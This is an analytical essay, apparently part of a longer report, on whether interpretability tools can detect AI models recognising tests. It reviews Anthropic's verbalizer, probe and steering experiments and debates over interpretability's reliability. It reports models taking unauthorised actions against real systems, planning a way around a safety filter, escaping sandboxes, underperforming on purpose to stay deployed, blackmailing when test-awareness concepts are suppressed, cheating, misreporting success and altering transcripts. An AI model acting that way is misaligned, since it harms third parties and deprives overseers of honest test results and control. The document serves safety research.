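Both results are consistent with a model that had unspoken doubts. But the verbalizer is itself a Claude model, and may have drawn its own conclusions. Anthropic showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 the results of its actions one at a time, and the copies judged that 79% came from real systems. During the incident, Mythos 5 clearly recognised signs of a real system in only about 1% of its actions. If the verbalizer recovered the contents of a payment page from an activation, it could have concluded that the page was real even if Mythos 5 had not. Running the NLA on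 exercises that really were simulated would help separate these explanations, because any "real" readings there would be false alarms.

The investigators also paused the transcript at many points and asked Mythos 5 whether its actions could cause real harm. Of the 2,430 answers that called the situation simulated and harmless, 103 (4%) had NLA explanations that repeatedly showed signs of rationalisation. One explanation described the model as building a justification for continuing. Anthropic points out that the NLA may only have been describing the text, since the model was in fact writing an argument that its surroundings were simulated.

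The investigators made a comparison that could address this objection for a second model, an internal research model that broke into other organisations' systems. They found repeated signs of rationalisation in 10 of 210 answers where the model said it would stop if its target were real but then continued. They found no reliable signs in answers where it accepted that the target was real and stopped. This is suggestive, but if the comparison used only the 15 other answers in which the model promised to stop, a 5% rate would still produce no signs about half the time.

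Anthropic calls the Mythos 5 readings inconclusive on their own. Experiments on the model's behaviour better support the company's conclusion that the model's reasoning was biased. Mythos 5 admitted possible harm in 27% of answers when told that its reply was a private note, but in only 13% otherwise. Anthropic says it most trusts the model's written reasoning and its answers to questions, because researchers have the most experience interpreting them. It adds that both can be incomplete or misleading.

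A separate incident gives this conclusion some outside support. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions affecting real people and organisations in 9 of 43 test runs at the UK's AI Security Institute. The institute's researchers recreated the test in simulation and studied the model's actions, written reasoning and answers to questions. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model often gave invalid reasons for believing that its targets were simulated. The model also often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people.

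## Measuring whether Claude knows it is being tested

In the PyPI incident, Claude Mythos 5 treated real systems as simulated. Before a release, testers have the opposite problem, because their scenarios are simulated and the model may notice. If it does, its good behaviour is weaker evidence of how it would act outside the test.

A simple calculation shows how much recognising tests can weaken the evidence from good behaviour. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model is misaligned. Suppose also that a misaligned model misbehaves in 5% of the scenarios it believes are real but in none that it recognises as tests, and that a sound model always behaves well. If the model recognises none of 100 scenarios and behaves well in all of them, the chance of misalignment falls to about 0.07%. If it recognises 90, only the other ten provide any evidence, and the chance is still about 6%. If it recognises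 all 100, the chance stays at 10%, and adding more scenarios that it recognises would not lower it.

Recognition can distort tests of ability too. Kumari reports Anthropic's warning that a model might deliberately do badly on a test of dangerous abilities, for instance to improve its chances of release or to avoid closer monitoring. The 2026 overview *where we are on evaluation awareness* reports that when Apollo Research tested Meta's model Muse Spark, the model underperformed on purpose so that it would stay in use. The model also named Apollo and METR in its written reasoning and called the scenarios "classic alignment honeypots", meaning traps that tempt a model to misbehave.

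Anyone who reads Muse Spark's reasoning can see that it recognised the tests. Tools that read activations are useful when a model recognises a test but doesn't mention it. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, an April report on the model's abilities and safety tests, describes a detailed attempt to find such cases.

### Signs of awareness before each answer

Anthropic calls a model's awareness that it is being tested "evaluation awareness". It counts this awareness as verbalized if the model mentions an evaluation in its answer or written reasoning, and as latent if tools that read the model's internals suggest that the model thinks it is being evaluated. The hardest cases to find are unspoken, meaning latent but not verbalized.

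The team looked for these cases in their automated audits, where an AI investigator puts the model through invented scenarios. They first removed transcripts in which the instructions or the scenario mentioned evaluation or monitoring. They then ran an activation verbalizer on one token per turn, the colon just before the model's answer, where the model often stores information about what it will write next. A language model graded the verbalizer's explanations for signs of awareness.

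It found no awareness of either kind in 83.0% of turns, ambiguous signs in 9.4%, and awareness in the remaining 7.6%, usually unspoken. If all the ambiguous turns counted as awareness, the share would be 17%.

The figure also depends on what one counts. Unspoken awareness appeared at least once in 28.7% of the conversations within the audits, and in more than half of the full investigations. Anthropic notes that some investigations end with a debrief that discusses the test openly, which may inflate the figure for full investigations. The per-turn and per-conversation figures are compatible, because if every turn had an independent 7.6% chance of showing awareness, 27% of four-turn conversations would contain at least one such turn. The conversation is probably the better unit for judging a test, because a model that recognises a test in one turn presumably still recognises it in later turns.

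Unspoken awareness was especially common when the model faced shutdown, had a lot of autonomy in a high-stakes setting, or found evidence of wrongdoing during a routine task. These are also the scenarios where good behaviour would be most reassuring. Anthropic saw no obvious difference between the model's behaviour scores in these scenarios and in others.

The card includes four examples. In three, the model plays a cooking assistant that must secretly advertise for sponsors, a shopping assistant on an illegal marketplace that lists enriched uranium, and a credit union's assistant whose customer may be suicidal. In the fourth, a meditator asks the model about its consciousness. In its written text, the model treats all four as real, but the verbalizer's explanations describe them as tests. In the credit union case, they describe the assistant as "systematically evaluated against a rubric".

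Counts of how often a model says it is being tested are also hard to interpret. *Evaluation Awareness*, an online digest of the card, reports that Mythos Preview made about 30% more comments about being tested than Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic attributed the increase more to the model refusing more often and wording its refusals differently than to a change in how it reasons about tests.

### How much of the 7.6% is real

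A verbalizer can invent details, so Anthropic also ran it on real work. In about 2,700 turns from 465 coding sessions by its own staff, the verbalizer's explanations showed awareness of being tested in only seven, or about 0.3%. The model itself did not mention a test in any of them. The low rate shows that the verbalizer does not describe everything as a test.

But the coding sessions were mostly ordinary, while the audits were full of dramatic situations. As in the PyPI investigation, the verbalizer may have added its own inferences, for instance that a darknet uranium sale must be a test. Anthropic acknowledges that spurious signs of awareness could be more common in high-stakes use. If they appeared in 3% of the audit turns where the model had no awareness, they would make up more than a third of the 7.6%. Real conversations with distressed customers would be a better comparison for the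 credit union scenario than coding sessions.

The measurement could also be too low. The verbalizer read only one token per turn, and its explanations leave things out. Nobody can calculate how many cases it missed, because nobody has a set of turns in which Mythos Preview is known to have silently recognised a test.

As a second method, the team built a probe from the difference in mean activations between paired prompts. Both prompts in a pair described the same situation, but the team explicitly called it a test in only one of them. Anthropic describes the probe as somewhat noisy and only weakly correlated with the verbalizer's readings.

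A weak correlation could come from errors in either tool. The probe may have learned to recognise text that announces a test, and the team had removed transcripts of that kind. If so, there is reason to trust the verbalizer more than the probe, but the probe also provides little independent support for the 7.6%.

Anthropic was more confident about transcripts that both tools flagged, and it chose its four examples from these. Each was among the strongest 5% of the probe's readings. But two unrelated tools, one flagging 5% of turns and the other 7.6%, would both flag about 38 turns per 10,000 by chance. Four examples are therefore weak evidence that the tools detect the same thing. Comparing the number of turns that both tools flagged with the number expected by chance would be much more informative.

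### Thoughts about a grader

The verbalizer and the team's SAE also gave different results. In one coding task during training, Mythos Preview broke a rule about test files and reported success without mentioning the violation. Its written reasoning never referred to grading, but the verbalizer's explanations mentioned a grader at about 10% of the tokens, in phrases such as "grading will check this". The SAE had an active feature for knowingly breaking rules, but the team found no active feature for thinking about a grader.

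Anthropic trusted the verbalizer because its explanations mentioned grading for so many tokens, and suggested that the SAE might be too small to have learned the relevant feature. The repetition makes it less likely that the verbalizer invented the grading at random, but doesn't rule out a consistent bias. The task's instructions said that most of the model's reward would come from making failing tests pass. The verbalizer could have mentioned grading because the activations still carried information from those instructions, even if the model wasn't reasoning about how to satisfy a grader.

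The explanation for the missing feature is plausible because SAEs fail to recover many concepts. However, Anthropic had already matched some of this SAE's features to evaluation awareness and used them to monitor training, so its dictionary did contain related concepts. It could still have lacked a feature for graders, since a grader on a coding task differs from a safety test.

The lower the SAE's recall, the less its result should reduce confidence in the verbalizer. Suppose an investigator is 80% sure the model was thinking about a grader, and the SAE never shows a grader-related feature when the model isn't. Finding no feature lowers the investigator's confidence to 78% if the SAE detects these thoughts 9% of the time, and to 62% if it detects them 60% of the time. Anthropic's choice is reasonable if the SAE's recall is low, but nobody has measured its recall.

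In another case, a safety filter blocked something the model was writing, and the model planned a way around the block. SAE features for policy violations and secrecy were active, which suggests deliberate concealment, but according to the verbalizer, the model regarded its plan as legitimate. Anthropic reconciles the two readings by saying that the features were active because the model was avoiding a check, not because it believed this was wrong.

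That could well be right, but in both cases Anthropic relied on the verbalizer to decide what the model was thinking, even though the transcript couldn't confirm it. Anthropic also didn't test whether thoughts about a grader affected the model's actions in the training examples, including the false declaration about macros described earlier.

Anthropic studied this more thoroughly in its next major model, Claude Mythos 5. The model's *System Card* (June 2026) reports that awareness of graders increased during training and was lower in real use. Using steering to suppress this awareness changed how the model communicated in coding tasks. That change is better evidence that the awareness matters than more explanations mentioning a grader would be.

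### Suppressing test awareness

Anthropic used steering to find out whether recognising a test makes Mythos Preview behave better. The team built three directions, each from a pair of prompts. The first pair contrasted an agent that recognises a test with one that doesn't, the second contrasted monitored with unmonitored output, and the third contrasted an agent that behaves differently when observed with one that doesn't. The team subtracted each direction at every layer of the model during the audits.

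The team pushed the model's activations by about a tenth of their typical size, roughly the most they could without causing strange output. A push in any direction might change the model's behaviour, so as a control they also subtracted directions made from irrelevant pairs, such as a train arriving at a station and a train leaving it.

Suppressing any of the three awareness directions made the model mention tests less often and misbehave moderately more. Cooperation with users who wanted to misuse the model rose most, while obedience to harmful instructions from the operator rose less. Deception scores rose slightly, but no transcript scored above 4 out of 10. Power-seeking and self-preservation changed little. The irrelevant directions had smaller effects, or effects that the team could not distinguish from chance.

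Even with its awareness suppressed, Mythos Preview misbehaved less than Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 did without steering. If anything, this comparison favours the older models, because they kept whatever benefit they got from recognising the tests. The self-preservation result is also fairly reassuring. Shutdown scenarios had produced a lot of unspoken awareness, so suppressing it should have had a large effect there if awareness had been the main reason the model behaved well.

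The rise in cooperation with misuse is harder to interpret. A model that treats a conversation as a test also doubts that the user is what they claim to be, so suppressing the direction might make the model more trusting in general. It would then help more people with harmful requests even if it had never represented the conversation as a test. The train directions control for the disturbance that steering causes, but not for this change in trust. A direction for suspicion of the user, unrelated to evaluation, would be a more demanding control.

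It is also unclear how much awareness of being tested the steering removed. The model mentioned tests less often, but it may still have recognised them without saying so. If most of this unspoken awareness remained, the model's good behaviour depends on it more than the experiment suggests.

The Insider's *ИИ-модель Claude вела себя этично на проверках безопасности, потому что распознавала слежку* describes a July 2026 study in which Anthropic had an older model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, work as an email assistant. The model discovered that the executive about to shut it down was having an affair, but it never blackmailed the executive. The J-lens, a method that looks for internal concepts that can influence what a model says later, showed that "fake" and "fictional" were active before the model began to answer. When the researchers suppressed these concepts, the model resorted to blackmail in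 some runs.

This suggests that a model's good behaviour in a famous test scenario can depend partly on whether it recognises that the scenario is staged. But Sofroniew and colleagues found that pushing Claude towards desperation also made it blackmail an executive, so behaviour in this kind of scenario depends on more than test awareness.

### Directions that don't keep their effect

Other experiments in the Mythos Preview card show why it is difficult to generalise from one steering result. In one session, the model had searched for login credentials that nobody had given it. Moderately strengthening an SAE feature for unsafe and risky code made this search less likely, not more likely as one might expect, because the model stopped, said the task was unsafe and refused. Weakening the feature also made the search less likely, because the model stopped considering it and worked on the task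 by ordinary means.

In some other settings, moderate strengthening of the feature increased the bad behaviour, but further strengthening reduced it. Anthropic's explanation is that the feature represents both an unsafe action and disapproval of it, so a small increase makes the model consider the action and a larger one adds enough disapproval to stop it.

As support, the team points out that the ten emotion directions most similar to the feature are all unpleasant and agitated, with "hateful", "disgusted" and "enraged" at the top. Each of these three has a similarity of 0.13 to the feature, on a scale where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. That is well above the similarity of two random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions. But each of these emotions accounts for less than 2% of the feature's direction (0.13²), so most of the feature represents something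 else.

A developer monitoring this feature couldn't tell from a high reading alone whether the model was about to do something unsafe or to refuse. The same problem could affect the test-awareness directions, which Anthropic suppressed at one strength. A different strength might have had the opposite effect on some behaviours.

The team found a clearer pattern for emotions. They took internal coding sessions in which the model had done something destructive without permission, cut each one off just before that action, and had the model continue it many times while steering it in different ways. Steering it towards "peaceful" or "relaxed" made it deliberate less and act destructively more often. Steering it towards frustration, paranoia or traits such as caution had the opposite effect.

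Sessions without steering followed the same pattern, with calm emotions more active just before a destructive action than before a pause to think. This is stronger evidence than steering alone because it shows that the emotions vary as expected in normal operation. The evidence on test awareness is less consistent. Suppressing awareness increased misbehaviour, but scenarios with a lot of unspoken awareness did not have obviously better scores. The scenarios differ in many other ways, so this comparison is rough.

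Even the emotion result may not apply to other tasks. Frustration made Mythos Preview more careful, but desperation, which is also unpleasant, made Claude cheat more in the earlier coding experiments.

Anthropic also found that the same feature often affected behaviour differently at different stages of Mythos Preview's post-training, the later training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. The team could rarely explain a change in behaviour by a feature becoming more or less active, and sometimes learned more by searching the training data for a key phrase.

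This is a serious problem for the awareness experiment, which Anthropic ran on an earlier version of the model with slightly different scenarios. If the effects of the awareness directions changed later in training, the experiment would not show how much the released model's good behaviour depended on recognising tests.

### From 7.6% to 43%

Later Claude models recognised tests more often, or at least Anthropic detected it more often. In June the company reported that Claude Sonnet 5 mentioned tests significantly more than earlier models, and that test awareness in Mythos 5 was ["significant, and not always verbalized"]. On 9 November it released Claude Mythos 5.2 and Claude Fable 5.2, which are one model with different safeguards (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). The LessWrong post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema,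 2026) quotes the new system card's main figure for test awareness, 43%.

By then Anthropic was using a different scale. An AI investigator with interpretability tools examined each audit transcript, and a judge scored it from 1 to 10. A score of 1 means no sign of awareness. Scores from 2 to 5 mean the evidence is weak or the awareness isn't connected to anything the model does. A score of 6 or higher means the internal readings connect the awareness to a particular choice or action. The table compares this measurement with the one from April.

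| | Mythos Preview, April 2026 | Mythos 5.2, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Unit | One turn | One transcript |
| Evidence | Verbalizer explanations at one token, plus the model's text | Readings collected by an investigator with interpretability tools |
| What counts | Signs that the model thinks it is in a test | Awareness that seems to affect a particular choice |
| Result | 7.6% | 43% |

The figures were counted differently, so they do not show that awareness became almost six times as common. Counting whole transcripts raises the result, because a transcript needs only one sign of awareness to be counted, while counting only awareness that affected a choice lowers it. The most comparable figure for Mythos Preview is the 28.7% of conversations with unspoken awareness, but that includes awareness with no apparent effect.

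Comparisons on the new scale are safer. Claude Opus 5 scored 6 or higher on 32% of transcripts, Mythos 5.1 on 35% and Opus 5.5 on 36%. A better investigator or a more generous judge could explain some of the later rise to 43%. But Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that the 5.2 models also voiced suspicion of a test more often than any other recent Claude model. Detecting voiced suspicion doesn't require interpretability tools, so at least part of the increase is probably real.

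A score of 6 or higher is still a judge's interpretation of a transcript. When a model privately recognises a request for uranium as a test and refuses, a judge can easily link the recognition to the refusal, but the model would almost certainly have refused anyway. Only an experiment that changes the model's awareness of being tested, or its reasons for that awareness, can show what difference the awareness made.

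### Whether awareness makes test results look better or worse

cheema criticises the 5.2 card for unclear wording about how common test awareness is, and for giving little or no estimate of its effect on behaviour, in either direction or size. The scoring rule answers part of this, since a score of 6 or higher is supposed to mean that awareness affected a choice. But it leaves out the direction. A model that refuses a harmful request because it suspects a test can get the same score as one that agrees because it thinks nothing is at stake. The 43% therefore can't tell a reader whether the audits make the model look safer or more dangerous than it is.

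Anthropic's steering test on an earlier version of Mythos Preview gave an estimate of both direction and size. The Mythos 5 card also has a section on suppressing test awareness. If cheema's description is correct, the 5.2 card is less informative on this point than the earlier cards.

Anthropic accepts that the increase makes the 5.2 models' behaviour in real use harder to predict. It says it also relies on monitoring during training, reviews of internal transcripts and outside testing. Its overall judgement has stayed much the same. In September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as low, and the company also rated the risk of unsafe behaviour in high-stakes situations as low for the 5.2 models. It has not published a level of test awareness that would change such a rating.

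An outside experiment suggests that the effect can be large for Fable 5.2. Two days after the release, *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) described giving the model a task with a tempting way to cheat. The model cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line barely affected Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57% of runs without it and 53% with it.

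The experiment used a single task, and peralice calls the findings very tentative, but they show how recognising a test could make a model look more honest than it is. If Fable 5.2 had already recognised the test in 43% of the runs without the extra line, and cheated in 7% of those, its overall rate of 34% would mean it cheated in about 54% of the runs it took to be real, nearly as often as Fable 5.1. On these assumptions, almost all of the apparent improvement would come from recognising the test, though the 43% comes from Anthropic's audits and may not apply to this task.

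The same doubt applies to one of the best results in Anthropic's own testing. The company ran more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox, a closed environment meant to keep an agent away from other systems. Most could not be solved from inside the sandbox. Mythos 5 used something outside the sandbox in 39% of scenarios, Mythos 5.1 in 21%, Opus 5.5 in 3.3% and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%.

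A model that recognises such a scenario as a trap would naturally stay inside the sandbox. However, Opus 5.5 and Mythos 5.1 had almost the same awareness scores in the audits (36% and 35%) but very different results in the sandbox. Unless Opus 5.5 was much better at recognising these scenarios, something other than test awareness must explain most of the difference.

Test awareness can also make a model look worse. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) describes a study by Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen that compared how well six OpenAI models respected warnings in a test and in similar real coding sessions. All six did worse in the test, by 10 to 37 percentage points. The models wrote that they were in an evaluation in 57–84% of test runs, depending on the model.

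The models' guesses about the purpose of the test seem to have mattered most. The models succeeded in 61% of the runs where they correctly guessed that it measured respect for warnings. They succeeded in only 23% of the runs where they thought it measured resistance to malicious instructions planted in the material, presumably because ignoring the warning then looked like the right answer. Hsu and Arnesen caution that the real cases matched the test only approximately. Still, a developer who knew only how often these models recognised a test would probably have got the direction of the bias wrong.

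The models also mistakenly wrote that they were in an evaluation in 5–24% of the real sessions. A tool that detects test awareness during real use can therefore be correct. Mythos Preview may have suspected a test in some of the seven turns that Anthropic found in its staff's coding sessions.

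## How much reliability researchers expect

Researchers who agree on how well interpretability tools work today still disagree about how reliable the tools can become and how much effort they deserve compared with methods that read only a model's text. They disagree mainly about whether a developer needs to understand a whole model, whether interpretability tools and text-based methods miss the same cases, and whether a model's written reasoning will stay informative.

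### Amodei's goal for 2027

Amodei's *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025) makes the best-known case that high reliability is within reach. His long-term aim is a "brain scan" for AI models, a check-up that would be highly likely to find many kinds of fault, including tendencies to deceive people or seek power. He would bet strongly that interpretability will get there within 5–10 years. Anthropic also set itself a nearer goal of using interpretability to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. Amodei considered this urgent because he thought AI systems equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive as soon as 2026 or 2027.

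Amodei's main argument is that people can't rely on a model's behaviour to tell whether it is deceptive, because a deceptive model would use its behaviour to deceive them. He compares this to finding out whether someone is a terrorist by asking them. Training doesn't solve the problem, since it may reward a model for merely appearing aligned. Amodei therefore wants interpretability to work like a test set, the data researchers keep out of training so they can check the result fairly.

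A test set stops being useful once developers train on it. Amodei warns against training a model directly on interpretability readings, and against consulting them too often while adjusting a training run. Suppose a scan misses 10% of faulty models, and a developer retrains the model after every alarm without removing the fault. If the misses are independent, at least one of the first five versions has a 41% chance (1 − 0.9⁵) of passing.

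Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that Anthropic's interpretability team used to concentrate on fully explaining networks by breaking them into parts, and now favours research likely to help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Anthropic already runs production monitors built on tools that translate activations into text, but the team does not yet consider these tools reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. The team also wants to catch misbehaviour during training and trace its causes. This is sensible, but each correction based on what the tools find makes them a less independent check on the finished model.

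Anthropic therefore seems unlikely to reach its 2027 goal on time. In its auditing game, auditors with natural language autoencoders (NLAs) found a known hidden motive only 12–15% of the time when they couldn't see the training data. The goal is too vague to test, though, because Amodei didn't define "reliably" or list the problems that count. A tool could also detect most faults and still not be good enough to serve as a primary defence. It is too early to judge the 5–10 year bet.

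Amodei's position on slowing down has changed too. In 2025 he was sceptical that even companies in democratic countries could slow down, and thought interpretability was the most likely source of "smoking gun" evidence of danger. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* reports that in November 2026 Anthropic delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, and Amodei called for mandatory risk assessments, independent testing and measures to control the pace of development. That plan depends more on auditors and regulators than on interpretability. Much of the alarming evidence so far has come from text, and Anthropic found its own models' break-ins by searching transcripts.

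### DeepMind's turn to measurable problems

Neel Nanda once believed that interpretability was a realistic path to highly reliable safeguards, but he argued against this in May 2025. He loosely defines high reliability as a 99.9% chance of stopping a catastrophe. By the rule of three, demonstrating that would take about 3,000 independent trials without a failure.

Nanda complains that people who rightly distrust a model's outputs don't hold readings of its internals to the same standard. The tools miss concepts, and researchers have no independent record of a model's thoughts to check them against. A model may have some tidy mechanisms and many half-learned rules of thumb, and nobody can be sure that deception would be among the tidy mechanisms. A capable model might also learn to arrange its computations so that the tools can't read them. Ruling out deception is especially hard, because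 nobody knows whether it would take understanding 99% of a model or 99.99%. Nanda is more optimistic about using interpretability to show that a model is misaligned.

Nanda doubts that black-box methods, which rely on outputs instead, could reliably safeguard a system far more intelligent than people either. He recommends combining imperfect checks that make different errors. For example, a probe that needs little compute could run on everything and trigger a monitor that needs more, as in Google's cascade. Nanda also says that large numbers of AI researchers might make breakthroughs he can't foresee. That possibility matters more now that AI agents can test and describe neurons one at a time.

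Nanda thinks the most ambitious vision for the field is probably dead, according to Wiblin, who interviewed him. Nanda and seven colleagues at Google DeepMind explained what they do instead in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025). They start from a goal that would help advanced AI go well, such as stopping models from acting differently when tested. They then choose a "proxy task" that they can measure now, such as suppressing that behaviour in one current model. They try simple methods first and develop complicated ones only if the simple ones fail.

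Their main example comes from Anthropic, where Claude Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved in 0% of the existing alignment tests, apparently because it had become much better at recognising them. Anthropic's researchers took the difference in activations between a single pair of prompts, one about a test and one about real use, and subtracted it while the model ran. The misbehaviour rate rose to about 8%. In his talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda says the field's attempts at near-complete understanding were useless for this. Sparse autoencoders, which the DeepMind team had studied for most of 2024, did not beat the simple subtraction.

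The example supports using simple methods, but nobody knows how accurate the 8% is, because nobody knows how often Sonnet 4.5 would misbehave in real use. The subtraction only partly suppressed the model's awareness of being tested, which would make the figure too low, while side effects of steering could make it too high. The DeepMind team calls ruling out such side effects a core difficulty. It also warns that a lie detector could do very well on a proxy task by catching models that openly write that they should lie, but still miss strategic deception.

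One reply to *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* on the Alignment Forum argues that the uses of the most important breakthroughs are nearly impossible to predict, and asks readers to imagine Newton or Darwin trying to do this before they had a theory. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* (2026) objects that measurable tasks crowd out understanding, because interpretability methods have to compete with black-box methods that take fewer resources, and only the methods that win are kept. It argues that NLAs fail at both monitoring and understanding, because they can invent the thoughts they are supposed to monitor and nobody can trace which part of an activation produced an explanation.

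DeepMind replies that researchers can test understanding too. They can try to find a hidden goal that somebody else trained into a model, or predict the smallest change to a prompt that will stop a model from deceiving. This answers the second objection better than the first. The team leaves room for curiosity, but aims to spend only about two weeks exploring before looking for a task that validates the result, which is too short for work like Newton's. It doesn't call for ambitious work to stop, but considers it one bet among several and thinks most additional researchers would achieve more elsewhere.

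### As written reasoning becomes less informative

Lindsey gives a different reason for reading internals. Anthropic's team has become more concerned that black-box monitoring will get worse as models do more of their thinking without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning, and OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

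A model may write out its reasoning because it has to or because it tends to. On a hard enough problem, it needs the text as working memory, so a monitor can see at least some of the steps that the answer depends on. On an easier problem, writing is only a habit, which further training could change. *Monitor AI's Decision-Making Black Box* (Crouse, 2025) describes a position paper on this by researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other institutions, who say it is unclear how much of monitoring's success comes from necessity and how much from habit. As a model gets better at silent reasoning, it needs the text for fewer problems, but it may keep writing its reasoning anyway. The Mythos 5.2 result therefore shows that the model could hide more of its reasoning, but doesn't establish that it does.

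The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) also warns that some of the most useful monitoring techniques could degrade as AI develops. The position paper asked developers to consider how their decisions affect monitoring, and Mathur reports that Anthropic now assesses this before it uses significant algorithmic advances in training.

Text monitors can still be very useful. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) quotes OpenAI's claim that its current monitor of written reasoning, which wasn't running at the time, would have alerted its security team more than a day before its agents broke into Hugging Face. This is encouraging, but a retrospective result on one incident doesn't show how many false alarms the monitor raises, and the new monitors that Anthropic tested would have missed the PyPI incident.

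Lindsey's argument also has a gap. If text becomes less informative, developers will need internal tools more, but the tools won't become more reliable and may become harder to check. Cooney and colleagues, for instance, relied on written reasoning to confirm what their models believed. If models stop writing down their reasoning, researchers will lose one of the few ways to label lies and therefore to measure how many a probe misses.

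Seth and Sankarapu argue that even excellent behavioural tests can't support some safety claims. Suppose one model conceals a goal during testing, while another has no such goal. Both produce the same test results, so a developer can't use those results to tell which model has the hidden goal. They accept behavioural tests as enough to show that a model has a capability, or to put bounds on its bias, but not to show that it has no hidden goal.

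They compare this limit with 21 laws, guidelines and other governance instruments, and find that the required evidence assumes more access than outside evaluators can get, which they call an audit gap. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, for instance, requires human overseers to be able to "correctly interpret" a system's output but sets no standard of accuracy, so a picture of which words the model attended to could technically satisfy this requirement.

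The two test records are identical only if the first model is good enough at concealment. Developers can test for that ability, as Anthropic did for its August 2026 *Risk Report*. A model might deliberately do badly on those tests, but they still provide some evidence. The argument also applies to internal tools, because if a hidden goal doesn't affect a probe's reading, the probe can't distinguish that model from one without a hidden goal. Seth and Sankarapu accept that interpretability is not mature enough to close the gap on its own, but they overrate probes when they describe their coverage as strong. They cite the high scores of Apollo's probe, which performed much worse on models trained to lie.

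### The case for working from the outside

In the 2023 essay *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability*, Charbel-Raphaël Segerie reviewed the ways interpretability was supposed to reduce risks from AI. Segerie argued that most of these aims would be easier to achieve without interpretability, was particularly doubtful about using it to detect deception, and thought it attracted too large a share of the people working on AI safety.

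Later events have supported much of this. Sparse autoencoders disappointed people who wanted better detectors, and Google DeepMind and Anthropic have both moved away from trying to explain whole networks. The clearest exceptions are Google's misuse probe and the steering of Sonnet 4.5. Neither required an explanation of how the network works, so a sceptic can accept both results and still doubt the original programme.

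Researchers in AI control, who design safeguards meant to hold even if a model is trying to defeat them, add that after finding a deceptive model, a developer may also need to convince other people that it is deceptive, or to keep using it safely. A probe reading is probably less persuasive to a regulator than a record of what the model did, and it gives little help with using the model safely. Much control research already assumes that nobody can monitor the model's written reasoning, so it doesn't depend on that reasoning staying informative.

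Nanda disagrees about persuasion. A model that left a serious security hole in important monitoring code might have done so deliberately or out of confusion. Nanda thinks people won't respond properly without a rigorous explanation of what happened and why, and that interpretability researchers are well placed to provide one. But they may not need to read activations to do it. In Anthropic's investigation of the PyPI incident, rerunning the model with edited evidence was more informative than the NLA readings.

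OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* shows how much a developer can learn about alignment from behaviour alone. It describes three methods: fixed tests for known faults, observation during training and real use, and AI agents that try to provoke misbehaviour. Models' awareness of being tested distorts the fixed tests, as it did in Hsu and Arnesen's study of whether OpenAI's models respect warnings. But the models that did better in that study's test also tended to do better in real use, so the test was still useful for comparing them.

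This is a good argument against the view that test awareness makes testing worthless. It gives less support to an absolute claim about safety, because a test can rank models correctly and still give a very inaccurate estimate of how often each one misbehaves. Also, OpenAI could compare the test with real use only because ignoring a warning leaves a visible trace, so a model that successfully hid its misconduct would look good in both.

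### Whether full understanding is necessary

Some of this disagreement disappears once people specify which claim they want to support, because only the claim that a model has no faults requires nearly complete understanding. Amodei reports that Anthropic found more than 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized model, but suspects that even a small model may contain at least a billion concepts. If so, the researchers had found about 3% of them.

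Cammarata hopes that the remaining work will get easier, because each neuron that researchers understand limits what its neighbours could mean, as in a crossword. On this view, understanding a whole network may be easier than understanding only the parts that matter for safety, because "deception" is probably made of many smaller pieces that researchers might not recognise without understanding the rest. Cammarata says it is highly speculative that this could soon make interpretability far more tractable. Mowshowitz reports that OpenAI staff outside interpretability were very excited about the idea and that interpretability researchers were less enthusiastic, and he concludes that the field isn't about to be solved.

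One proposal would avoid the need to prove that a model contains no deception. If researchers understood 99.9% of a model, they could build a new one from the parts they understood and leave out the rest, along with any deception in it. The new model would have to work well enough to be worth using, and current methods are a long way from that. Anthropic's NLAs describe single activations, not a whole model, and fail to account for 20–40% of the variation in them. A part could also carry information that its description doesn't reveal to a reader, as with Qwen's multiplications.

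### Whether the methods miss the same cases

To serve as one layer among several, interpretability must make different errors from the other layers. The best evidence that it can comes from Anthropic's misuse classifiers, where adding a probe to a text classifier caught more attacks than adding a second text classifier. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also found signs in Claude's activations that it was aware of being tested when it had not said so.

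Results on deliberate concealment are less encouraging. In a 2025 auditing game, auditors had to distinguish models that were underperforming on purpose from models that were less capable. Neither black-box methods nor simple readings of the models' internals worked consistently. Further training worked better because it restored the full performance of models that had been holding back. But it also improved some of the honest models, which could lead auditors to wrongly flag them.

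The Hugging Face break-in would have been a good chance to compare the two kinds of evidence. As Henry recounts, investigators from METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that works on AI control, spent six days at OpenAI and worked mainly from about 1,300 transcripts and the agents' message board. METR found that agents had made small changes to roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, and it couldn't rule out better-hidden changes that it had missed.

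Henry, who wants developers to read models' internals, found no mention of activations or interpretability in METR's 91-page report. METR could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI said its own researchers couldn't either. The incident shows that a text record can be unreliable, but nobody can now find out whether a probe would have been more reliable.

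## What validation on a current model would require

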